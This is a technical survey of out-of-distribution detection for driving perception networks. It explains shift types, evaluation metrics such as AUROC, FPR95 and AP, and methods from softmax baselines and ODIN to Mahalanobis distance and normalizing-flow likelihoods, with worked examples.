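# Out-of-distribution detection for camera and lidar perception networks

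## What the detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model differs from its training data. In driving, the model is a perception network, which turns camera images or lidar scans into a description of the street. The inputs of concern range from a sofa lying in the lane to a familiar street under snow. Inputs that resemble the training data in both object classes and conditions count as in-distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and uses driving to explain why the task matters, since a car should raise an alert and hand control to a person when it meets an object or scene absent from its training.

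### Pixels, boxes and points

A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel of a camera image a class label, such as road, car or person. An object detector outputs boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar networks either label every point or place three-dimensional boxes around groups of points.

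All of these networks choose from a list of classes that engineers fix before training. For camera segmentation the usual list is the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street images. The last layer of the network computes one raw number per class, the logit z, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(class k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum includes only the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one, leaving none for "something else". A pixel on the sofa gets whichever known label has the largest logit, perhaps road or car. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that such a network cannot place an object in "none of the known categories" and also tends to be overconfident. Most object detectors can fail in a second way, because they have a background option and an unknown object assigned to it gets no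 box.

The winning probability is often low for a strange object, but nothing in the training guarantees it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks. It has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so if a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier confidently labels it a truck. They conclude that using such classifiers to detect novel objects is fundamentally mistaken, but the example alone doesn't support so strong a claim. Their experiments cover image classification rather than driving, though the same problem applies to any classifier with a fixed list of classes.

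An OOD detector adds a further number, the OOD score: the higher it is, the more likely the input is out-of-distribution. Engineers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags whatever scores above it. The score can belong to

- the whole image, which suits fog or snow but does not locate an object;
- each pixel, giving a score map as large as the image;
- each object, meaning each box that an object detector has output;
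- each lidar point.

The choice of what to score limits what the detector can catch. If it scores only boxes, it cannot flag an object that the network predicts no box for, however unusual the object is.

### New objects and new conditions

The literature divides departures from the training data into two types. Write X for the input and Y for its correct label. In a covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays as it was:

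P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X), with P_test(Y | X) = P_train(Y | X)

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A car in the dark is still a car, but contrast and brightness have changed. (Yang and colleagues write the condition with P(Y) unchanged instead.)

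In a semantic shift the labels themselves change:

P_test(Y) ≠ P_train(Y)

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose perception system has learned to recognise cars and then encounters a bicycle. The new class changes P(Y), the distribution of classes, but P(Y) can also change without any new kind of object. This happens when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians, an example that *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) classifies as "label shift". Unknown objects are the narrower case in which a class has probability zero in training and more than zero on the road.

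The formulas vary between papers, and even within one. Wang and colleagues at one point define semantic shift as a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) fixed. Hodge and colleagues call this concept shift, a change in what a label means. The contents of the test sets are a better guide to what researchers mean than the formulas are.

On a real road, new classes and new conditions can appear together, as when a sofa lies in snow, so it is easy to build a detector that reacts to the snow rather than the sofa. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing methods rely heavily on covariate shift even when they are meant to find new classes, and so tend to flag known classes under new conditions.

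Both shifts come in degrees, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades test images by their distance from the training data, separately for semantic content and for style or lighting. A near-distribution shift still closely resembles the training data, and the standard example in traffic is an unfamiliar type of vehicle. Studies disagree about whether such a vehicle should count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Chan and colleagues count unknown vehicles as anomalies, but not a car in a novel colour, though they admit that the border between cars, vans and rickshaws is fuzzy. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) treats an atypical vehicle as a rare member of a known class and reserves "OOD" for entirely unknown categories. An unusual delivery trike could therefore be a target in one study and background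 in the other.

### New, wrong or dangerous

Whether an input is new, whether the network is wrong about it, and whether there is a hazard on the road are separate questions, and a good deal of writing on OOD detection slides from one to another. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the first two formally. Let f(x) be the network's answer and Ω(x) the true one. The network's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right:

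D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect novelty detector flags every input outside the training distribution, while a perfect error detector flags every input outside D_f, the set of inputs the network handles correctly. The training data alone determine what the novelty detector should flag, whereas D_f changes whenever engineers retrain the network.

Guérin and colleagues show the gap between novelty and error by brightening the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. Nobody can say at which factor the images become OOD. A detector that rejected everything at factor 2 would reject about four correct answers for every error it prevented. Missing an error is more dangerous, and a novelty detector will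 by design miss errors on inputs that look just like the training data. Novelty guarantees an error only when the input belongs to a new class, since the correct label is not on the network's list.

Hodge and colleagues make the same distinctions with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the car is meant for. A rare European sign with only a few training images reflects a gap in the data. If the network failed to learn a sign because of its training settings, the gap is in the model, and the input can be an ordinary one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate kind of monitor for each of these problems, using runway detection during landing as its case. The paper adds that a threatening input may not cause a failure, because the network may cope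 with it.

None of this shows whether the car is in danger. Half of Chan and colleagues' benchmark addresses that question. In its obstacle task, the target is any object on the road, known or unknown. Sinha and colleagues go further and would judge an unusual input by its effect on the whole robot's decisions. A few invented cases show the many ways the answers can combine.

| Situation | New input? | Network wrong? | Hazard? |
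|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa in the lane, output "road" | yes | yes | yes |
| Parked car in an unusual paint colour, output "car" | yes | no | no |
| Sculpture on the verge, output "building" | yes | yes | no |
| Pedestrian crossing a familiar street, output "pole" | no | yes | yes |
| Pedestrian crossing a familiar street, output "person" | no | no | yes |

The painted car and the sculpture are examples of benign novelty, new inputs that pose no hazard or that the network handles correctly anyway. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign, since needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to deploy. Ordinary perception and planning should handle the case in the last row, and an OOD detector should not flag it.

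### From scores to metrics

The choice of threshold involves a trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of OOD items (images, pixels, boxes or lidar points) that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are OOD.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random in-distribution item, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect dogs from the distance between the network's internal features, with an AUROC of 0.537.

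FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector flags 95% of OOD items. Average precision (AP), which many papers call AUPRC, averages precision over all levels of recall. Swapping which class counts as positive changes both metrics but leaves AUROC unchanged. Yang and colleagues describe a convention in which the normal items are the positives, so anyone comparing FPR95 or AP across papers needs to check which class each paper treats as positive.

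A single camera image shows why the choice of metric matters so much. An image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has 2,097,152 of them. Suppose an unknown object covers 1,600, or 0.08% of the image, which is also the mean object size that Chan and colleagues give for LostAndFound, a dataset of lost cargo and similar obstacles. At 95% recall the detector finds 1,520 of the object's pixels. Shoeb and colleagues list FPR95 values for many methods on the obstacle task of SegmentMeIfYouCan; the lowest is 0.08%, and one of the oldest and simplest scores has 16.6%. Applied to this image, they give:

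| FPR95 | Correctly flagged pixels | Falsely flagged pixels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 1,520 | about 1,680 | about 48% |
| 16.6% | 1,520 | about 348,000 | about 0.4% |

Even with the best published value, more than half of the flagged pixels are false positives. With the other value, the flagged pixels cover a sixth of the image, and the object accounts for only a tiny fraction of them.

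The calculation is only an illustration, because the published rates pool the pixels of a whole test set and any single image can come out better or worse. Some benchmarks also score only the road area. In the obstacle data of Chan and colleagues, known road pixels make up about 39% of the images. With that share, the false pixels in the example drop to roughly 660 and 136,000, and precision rises to about 70% and 1.1%, respectively.

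AUROC does not reflect this problem because both of its axes are rates within a group, so the ratio of ordinary to unknown pixels does not affect the curve. If a detector has an FPR95 of 1%, its true positive rate is at least 0.95 at every false positive rate above 1%. Its AUROC is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, which looks excellent. But in the full example image it would flag about 21,000 ordinary pixels along with the 1,520 correct ones, for a precision below 7%. AP falls sharply in such a case, which is why Chan and colleagues and Shoeb and colleagues prefer it for pixels.

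AP depends on how common the unknown pixels are. A detector that scored pixels at random would have an AP equal to the unknown pixels' share of the scored area. Based on the pixel counts that Chan and colleagues publish, that share is about 14% in their anomaly data, where objects are often large, and about 0.3% in their obstacle data. An AP of 20% is therefore poor on the anomaly data but far above chance on the obstacle data.

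A high AP also doesn't mean that a detector finds nearly all unknown pixels. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues on a cleaned version of LostAndFound, one method has an AP of 83.7% and an FPR95 of 100%. It ranks most unknown pixels very well, but to catch 95% of them, the threshold has to be so low that the method flags every ordinary pixel too.

All the pixel metrics favour large objects. If a test set held one object of 10,000 pixels and another of 400, a detector could miss the small one completely and still have a recall of 96%. Chan and colleagues therefore also count components, meaning connected regions of unknown pixels. For each true region they compute an adjusted overlap, sIoU: the pixels that the region shares with the predictions touching it, divided by the pixels in either, after removing those that belong to other true regions. The adjustment keeps one prediction that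 covers two neighbouring objects from counting against the detector. A true region counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a limit τ and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted region is a false alarm (FP) if the share of it lying on true unknown pixels is τ or less. The component-level F1 score is then

F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

and Chan and colleagues average it over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

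Pixel-level and obstacle-level scores can give very different impressions. The best method in the 2021 obstacle results had a pixel-level AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8%, but at τ = 0.5 it failed on 177 of the 388 obstacles and added 158 false regions, for an F1 of about 56%. The method partly covered some of those 177, so the count overstates how many obstacles it missed entirely, but the count is closer than the pixel scores to what a driver would care about.

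Adding a detector can also make the network worse at segmenting the known classes, so researchers report mIoU, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions over those classes. Shoeb and colleagues note that mIoU is usually measured on the original training dataset and the OOD scores on another, so the two do not describe performance on the same scenes.

Component scores also require a fixed threshold, which AUROC and AP do not. By default, the benchmark of Chan and colleagues uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1, and finding that threshold requires the correct labels for the test images. A car on the road has no such labels, so its engineers have to set the threshold beforehand.

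## 2016–2020: scores computed from a classifier's output

The OOD scores that need the least computation reuse numbers that a trained classifier already computes. Researchers proposed half a dozen of them between 2015 and 2020, and none requires retraining the network. The early tests used photographs with one label each, often only 32 pixels wide. The same formulas apply to segmentation because a segmentation network computes a set of logits for every pixel.

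### OpenMax and the unknown class

An open-set classifier has to label inputs from its known classes correctly and reject inputs from any other class. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, argued that rejecting inputs with a low top softmax probability filters out uncertain inputs rather than unknown ones. They pointed to "fooling images", synthetic patterns that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with near certainty.

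Their alternative to softmax, OpenMax, uses the fact that the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. OpenMax checks whether the whole pattern of logits is typical of the predicted class:

1. For each known class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly.
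2. Measure how far those images lie from the average and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve F(d) estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for the class.
3. For a new input, take the ten largest logits and move part of each to an extra "unknown" class. The part grows with F(d).
4. Apply softmax to the known classes and the unknown class together. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the top probability is below a threshold.

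If zᵢ is the i-th largest logit and α = 10, step 3 is

wᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · Fᵢ(dᵢ),  new zᵢ = wᵢzᵢ,  z_unknown = Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)zᵢ

(The paper's printed algorithm has 1 − F where F stands here, which would penalise inputs for being close to the class average. The surrounding text makes clear that the opposite is meant.)

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The test set held 50,000 ordinary images, 15,000 images from 360 categories outside the 1,000, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, about 4.3% of the total. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images. But an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another kind of shark or an unfamiliar type of vehicle, produces a similar pattern of logits and will probably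 be accepted.

### The maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, went back to the simple approach and measured how well it works. Their OOD score is the top probability with its sign reversed:

s(x) = −maxₖ p(class k | x)

The top class probability can serve as an out-of-distribution score if it is usually higher for in-distribution images than for others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) did not claim that it is a sound measure of confidence, and their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

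Their test design became the standard. They trained a classifier on one dataset, mixed its test images with images from another dataset or with noise, and computed the AUROC. Against photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 91% for one trained on CIFAR-100. It was only 85% for the digit classifier against letters in printed typefaces, which look more like digits than most photographs do.

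The same score also separated the CIFAR-10 network's correct answers from its mistakes, with an AUROC of 93%. This is useful for catching errors of any kind, but it means that a high score alone doesn't show whether an object is new or a familiar one that the network misclassified. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still hard to beat.

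Softmax entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

H(x) = −Σₖ p(class k | x) · log p(class k | x)

The entropy of the softmax output is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes share it equally. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. In practice the difference may matter little. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy, and its results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability.

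### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the image

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the maximum softmax probability but changed what goes into it. Their method, ODIN, first divides every logit by a temperature T:

Sₖ(x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Ordinary softmax has T = 1, whereas ODIN often uses T = 1000. All the probabilities then lie close to 1/K, but their small differences still rank the images. Liang and colleagues expanded the formula for large T and found that the top probability depends mainly on

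U₁ − U₂/(2T)

where U₁ is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and U₂ is the average squared gap. In-distribution images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps to separate them from OOD images. But at the same U₁ they also tend to have a larger U₂, which works against the separation. A dog, for example, produces a "cat" logit close to its "dog" logit and a "truck" logit far below both. A high temperature makes the U₂ term negligible.

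ODIN then shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

To a first approximation, log S rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. In-distribution images tend to have larger gradients, so their probabilities rise more, which widens the gap between them and out-of-distribution images. Each image requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass.

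Liang and colleagues count in-distribution images as the positives, so their FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. For a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the miss rate on cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a Wide ResNet, it cut the rate on the same test from 38.9% to 23.4%.

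To obtain these gains, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose T and ε, then tested on the rest. A car would not have such images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this procedure yields a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the benchmark, though Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant. In a harder test, they trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unknowns, and the miss rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

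### Maximum logit and energy

With many classes, a low top probability is often innocent. A classifier that knows dozens of dog breeds may be certain that it has a dog in front of it and still divide the probability among several breeds. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skipped softmax and used the largest logit:

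s(x) = −maxₖ zₖ

On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the change raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. The average rose from 85.2% to 87.2% with ImageNet as the training data, and from 76.0% to 85.8% with Places365, a dataset of 365 scene types. Four fifths of the Places365 gain came from two of the five test sets, computer-generated blobs and close-ups of textures. On photographs of unfamiliar scenes, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. The same paper introduced a benchmark for unknown objects in driving scenes, where the maximum logit also beat the other scores tested.

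Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits into a single number, the energy:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

They recommend T = 1. The energy then never differs from the negative maximum logit by more than log K, and the two are almost equal when one class dominates. Its relation to softmax is

log maxₖ p(class k | x) = E(x) + maxₖ zₖ

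In-distribution images tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit. The two terms on the right therefore change in opposite directions, which cancels some of the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits because it depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits (8, 2, 1) for one input and (3, −3, −4) for another. Every logit of the second input is 5 lower, but both inputs have a top softmax probability of about 0.997. Their energies differ, at about −8.0 and −3.0. A third input, with logits (8, 8, 1), could be a familiar object that falls between two similar classes.

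| OOD score | (8, 2, 1) | (3, −3, −4) | (8, 8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative maximum softmax probability | −0.997 | −0.997 | −0.500 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.697 |
| ODIN at T = 1000, without the image change | −0.3348 | −0.3348 | −0.3341 |
| Negative maximum logit | −8 | −3 | −8 |
| Energy | −8.00 | −3.00 | −8.69 |

The first three scores rank the ambiguous third input as the most likely to be OOD and rank the other two equally. The maximum logit and the energy instead rank the second input as the most likely, because its logits are all small. Neither ranking is right in general, since the better one depends on whether unknown objects produce smaller logits.

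In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave one of its own test images and a photograph of a house number nearly equal top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but clearly different energies, −11.19 and −7.11. Over six OOD datasets, using energy instead of top probability as the score lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average miss rate from 51.0% to 33.0%, slightly better than ODIN's 35.7%. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was smaller, from 80.4% to 73.6%. Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six datasets, from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on house numbers.

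The theoretical case for energy is weaker than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues claim that energy is "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, because training raises the logit of the correct class, which lowers the energy of familiar images. But the usual training loss, −log p(correct class), depends only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 without changing the loss, so the loss alone doesn't tie energy to density.

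The loss spreads the logits apart, since it pushes the correct one up and the others down by the same total amount. This fits the finding in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that known and unknown images often have similar average logits, but known images have a higher maximum and lower values elsewhere. The paper proposes scoring images by the average gap between the largest logit and the rest, which is the U₁ that ODIN approaches at high temperature. If two inputs have the same average logit, the gap and the maximum logit rank them the same way. The uniform shift of 5 in the example is therefore an extreme case. The finding also helps explain why Liu and colleagues got worse results at high temperatures, where the energy ranks inputs almost entirely by their average logit.

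### Confidence far from the training data

All these scores assume that a network's outputs look different on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks this can fail badly. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

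z = Vx + a

Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit is

zₖ = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where vₖ is the row of V for class k. The class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ pulls away from the others in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem holds for almost every direction x if no region's V has two identical rows, a condition that Hein and colleagues call very weak. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, as well as average and max pooling. It does not cover the attention layers of transformers, which are not piecewise linear. It also requires unbounded inputs, but camera pixels have minimum and maximum values, so the theorem points to a possible problem with image networks without directly predicting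 their behavior.

To test whether the warning applies to valid images, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for handwritten digits. Scaling pushed pixel values outside the permitted range, so they clipped them back into it. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images, whichever of the four datasets they were trained on. A car is unlikely to meet scaled and clipped noise, but the result shows that valid pixel values alone do not prevent overconfidence.

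ODIN's temperature doesn't help, because for any fixed T the gaps between the scaled logits still grow without limit and the entropy goes to zero. Energy, which Liu and colleagues present as a remedy for this overconfidence, can fail in the same way. If the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is positive, the top logit rises and the energy falls, both without limit, so the input looks more and more familiar. Energy flags the input only if every logit eventually falls.

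### Averaging over several networks

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles draw on several predictions for the same input. Dropout switches off a random selection of units; the Monte Carlo version leaves it on after training and runs the network several times. A deep ensemble consists of separate networks trained from different random starting points. With M predictions, a common score is the entropy of their average:

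p̄(class k | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(class k | x),  s(x) = −Σₖ p̄(class k | x) · log p̄(class k | x)

This score is high if each prediction is uncertain, or if each is confident but they disagree. The second case offers a possible way around the theorem, because far from the data every member of an ensemble may be almost certain, but they need not all choose the same class. However, Hein and colleagues argue, citing a study of medical images, that such methods help calibrate confidence on familiar data but cannot be used for OOD detection. Results on road scenes are consistent with this view. In the obstacle comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, dropout and ensembles had APs of 4.9% and 1.1%, against 15.7% for plain maximum softmax probability. Dropout and ensembles also multiply the computing time, unless the predictions run in parallel.

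### How the scores compare now

The later scores are not necessarily better than the earlier ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet under common rules and found that none performed best on every dataset. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that many methods perform worse when moved to a different network architecture. ODIN's results on DenseNet and Wide ResNet had already suggested this.

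The older figures are mainly of historical interest because they predate the common rules. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method on OOD classes that do not appear in the test, whereas ODIN was originally tuned on images from the test datasets. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR, since a detector should not have to flag a known class as unknown.

OpenOOD reports results on near and far OOD datasets separately, and the AUROC is often much lower on the near ones. For ImageNet the split is partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by how hard they were for detectors. Another test adds images of known classes under new conditions, such as a blurred dog, to the in-distribution set, and this was a significant challenge for every method they tried.

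## 2018–2020: distance and density in feature space

The last layer of a classifier reduces a long list of internal numbers, the features, to one logit per class. In a common network for CIFAR-10, 512 features become ten logits, which discards much of what the network computed about the image. A sofa and a car might have similar logits but quite different features. Researchers therefore began to compare a new input's features with those of the training images, assuming that an unknown object's features would lie far from all of them.

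### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built such a detector on top of an ordinary trained classifier. Let f(x) be the features in the layer before the logits. The detector needs the mean of each class c, which has N_c training images, and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share:

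μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: yᵢ = c} f(xᵢ)

**Σ** = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i: yᵢ = c} (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, so a deviation of a given size adds more to the distance in directions where the known classes vary less.

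In an invented example, a network has two features. Cars average (0, 0) and trucks average (6, 0). Within each class, the variance is 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation. The score is the squared difference from the class mean in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25. All three inputs below are nearest to "car", and the last column gives the softmax probability from a classifier that fits these two classes perfectly.

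| Features | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis score | Probability of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.9999 |
| (0, 2) | 2.0 | 16.00 | 0.989 |
| (−3, 2) | 3.6 | 18.25 | 0.9999 |

In ordinary distance, (−3, 0) is farther from the car average than (0, 2) is, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 2) is four. Softmax gives the same output for the first and third inputs, because the second feature doesn't help separate cars from trucks and so has no effect on the probabilities.

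Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for using a shared covariance. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too, though other distributions can also lead to softmax. In support, they found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using softmax. This shows that the classes form well-separated clusters, but not that unknown objects fall outside them.

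The distance alone did not beat ODIN. When a ResNet (another convolutional network) was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with photographs of house numbers as the unknowns, the distance had a miss rate of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for maximum softmax probability and 13.5% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues then added two refinements. One shifts every pixel slightly to reduce the distance, much as ODIN shifts pixels to raise the top probability. The other computes distances in several layers and adds them using learned weights. Together, the refinements cut the miss rate to 3.6%.

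Lee and colleagues learned those weights using 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested on, a problem ODIN also had. They also tried a fairer version that replaced the OOD images with deliberately distorted in-distribution images. Many results hardly changed, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the miss rate on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN tuned on OOD images had a miss rate of 37.3% for this pair, which contradicts their remark that the fairer version outperforms it.

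### Nearest neighbours

A class mean is a poor summary when a class has several clusters. If buses seen from the front and from the side have quite different features, their mean lies in the empty space between, where the Mahalanobis score is lowest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution. It scales every feature vector to length one and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training vector as the score:

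s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, with z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖

The detector has to store the training features and search them for every input. An approximate search takes milliseconds when the whole image gets one score, but segmentation needs a score for every part of the image. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, counted more than 10,000 feature vectors per image in one layer of their network. They used only that one layer and 1,000 of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images to keep the search feasible.

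### When unfamiliar images are more likely

A generative model offers a more direct approach. It learns the probability density p(x) of the training images, and −log p(x) serves as the OOD score. A normalizing flow is a generative model that computes this density exactly. It transforms x by an invertible function g into a vector of the same size that should follow a standard Gaussian, so that

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

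where p_Z is the Gaussian density and the second term accounts for how much g stretches space around x. Because a density must integrate to one, raising it on the training images has to lower it somewhere else, presumably on unfamiliar images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that generative models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, and measured bits per dimension. This is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and images of house numbers 2.39. With 3,072 values per image, the log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise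 gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing.

PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct it, failed in the same way as Glow. Averaging five Glow models or stopping training early made almost no difference. The effect was one-sided, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

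### Four explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to contrast. If the training images p* and the unfamiliar images q have the same average pixel values, the gap in their expected log-likelihoods is approximately

½ Tr{∇² log p · (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariances of the pixels and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log-density at the mean. For flows whose stretching term is the same for every image, the relevant curvature is negative whatever the parameters. Images that vary less around the same mean therefore get a higher likelihood. House numbers do vary less than CIFAR-10 images in all three colour channels, and turning images greyer raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts. By the same reasoning, fog could make a street look more familiar to such a model. The derivation covers only this restricted kind of flow, however, and is a rough approximation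 even there.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, questioned the assumption that familiar images should have the highest density. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density peaks at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units away from it. Such a region, where samples actually fall, is the typical set. This explains how house numbers can have a high density under a model that never generates one. The remedy is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M images, the score is

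| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − h |

where h is the average of −log p over the training images.

The typicality score cannot detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods match those of the training data. Its success also varied drastically between generative models on the same pair of datasets. It can be applied to a single image, but averaging over a larger batch makes it more reliable only if the images are all familiar or all unfamiliar. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) consider this condition unrealistic for most uses in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Consecutive camera frames in fog might meet it, but frames showing a sofa on an otherwise ordinary street would not.

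Kirichenko and colleagues looked instead at how flows process images. A coupling layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to rescale and shift the others. The likelihood is high when the layer predicts the changed pixels accurately. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph, and a flow can learn this from clothing and apply it to digits without representing what either depicts. Later layers can also use information that earlier layers stored in the unchanged pixels, so a flow trained only on clothing could reproduce half of a handwritten digit almost perfectly, even though the other half doesn't determine it.

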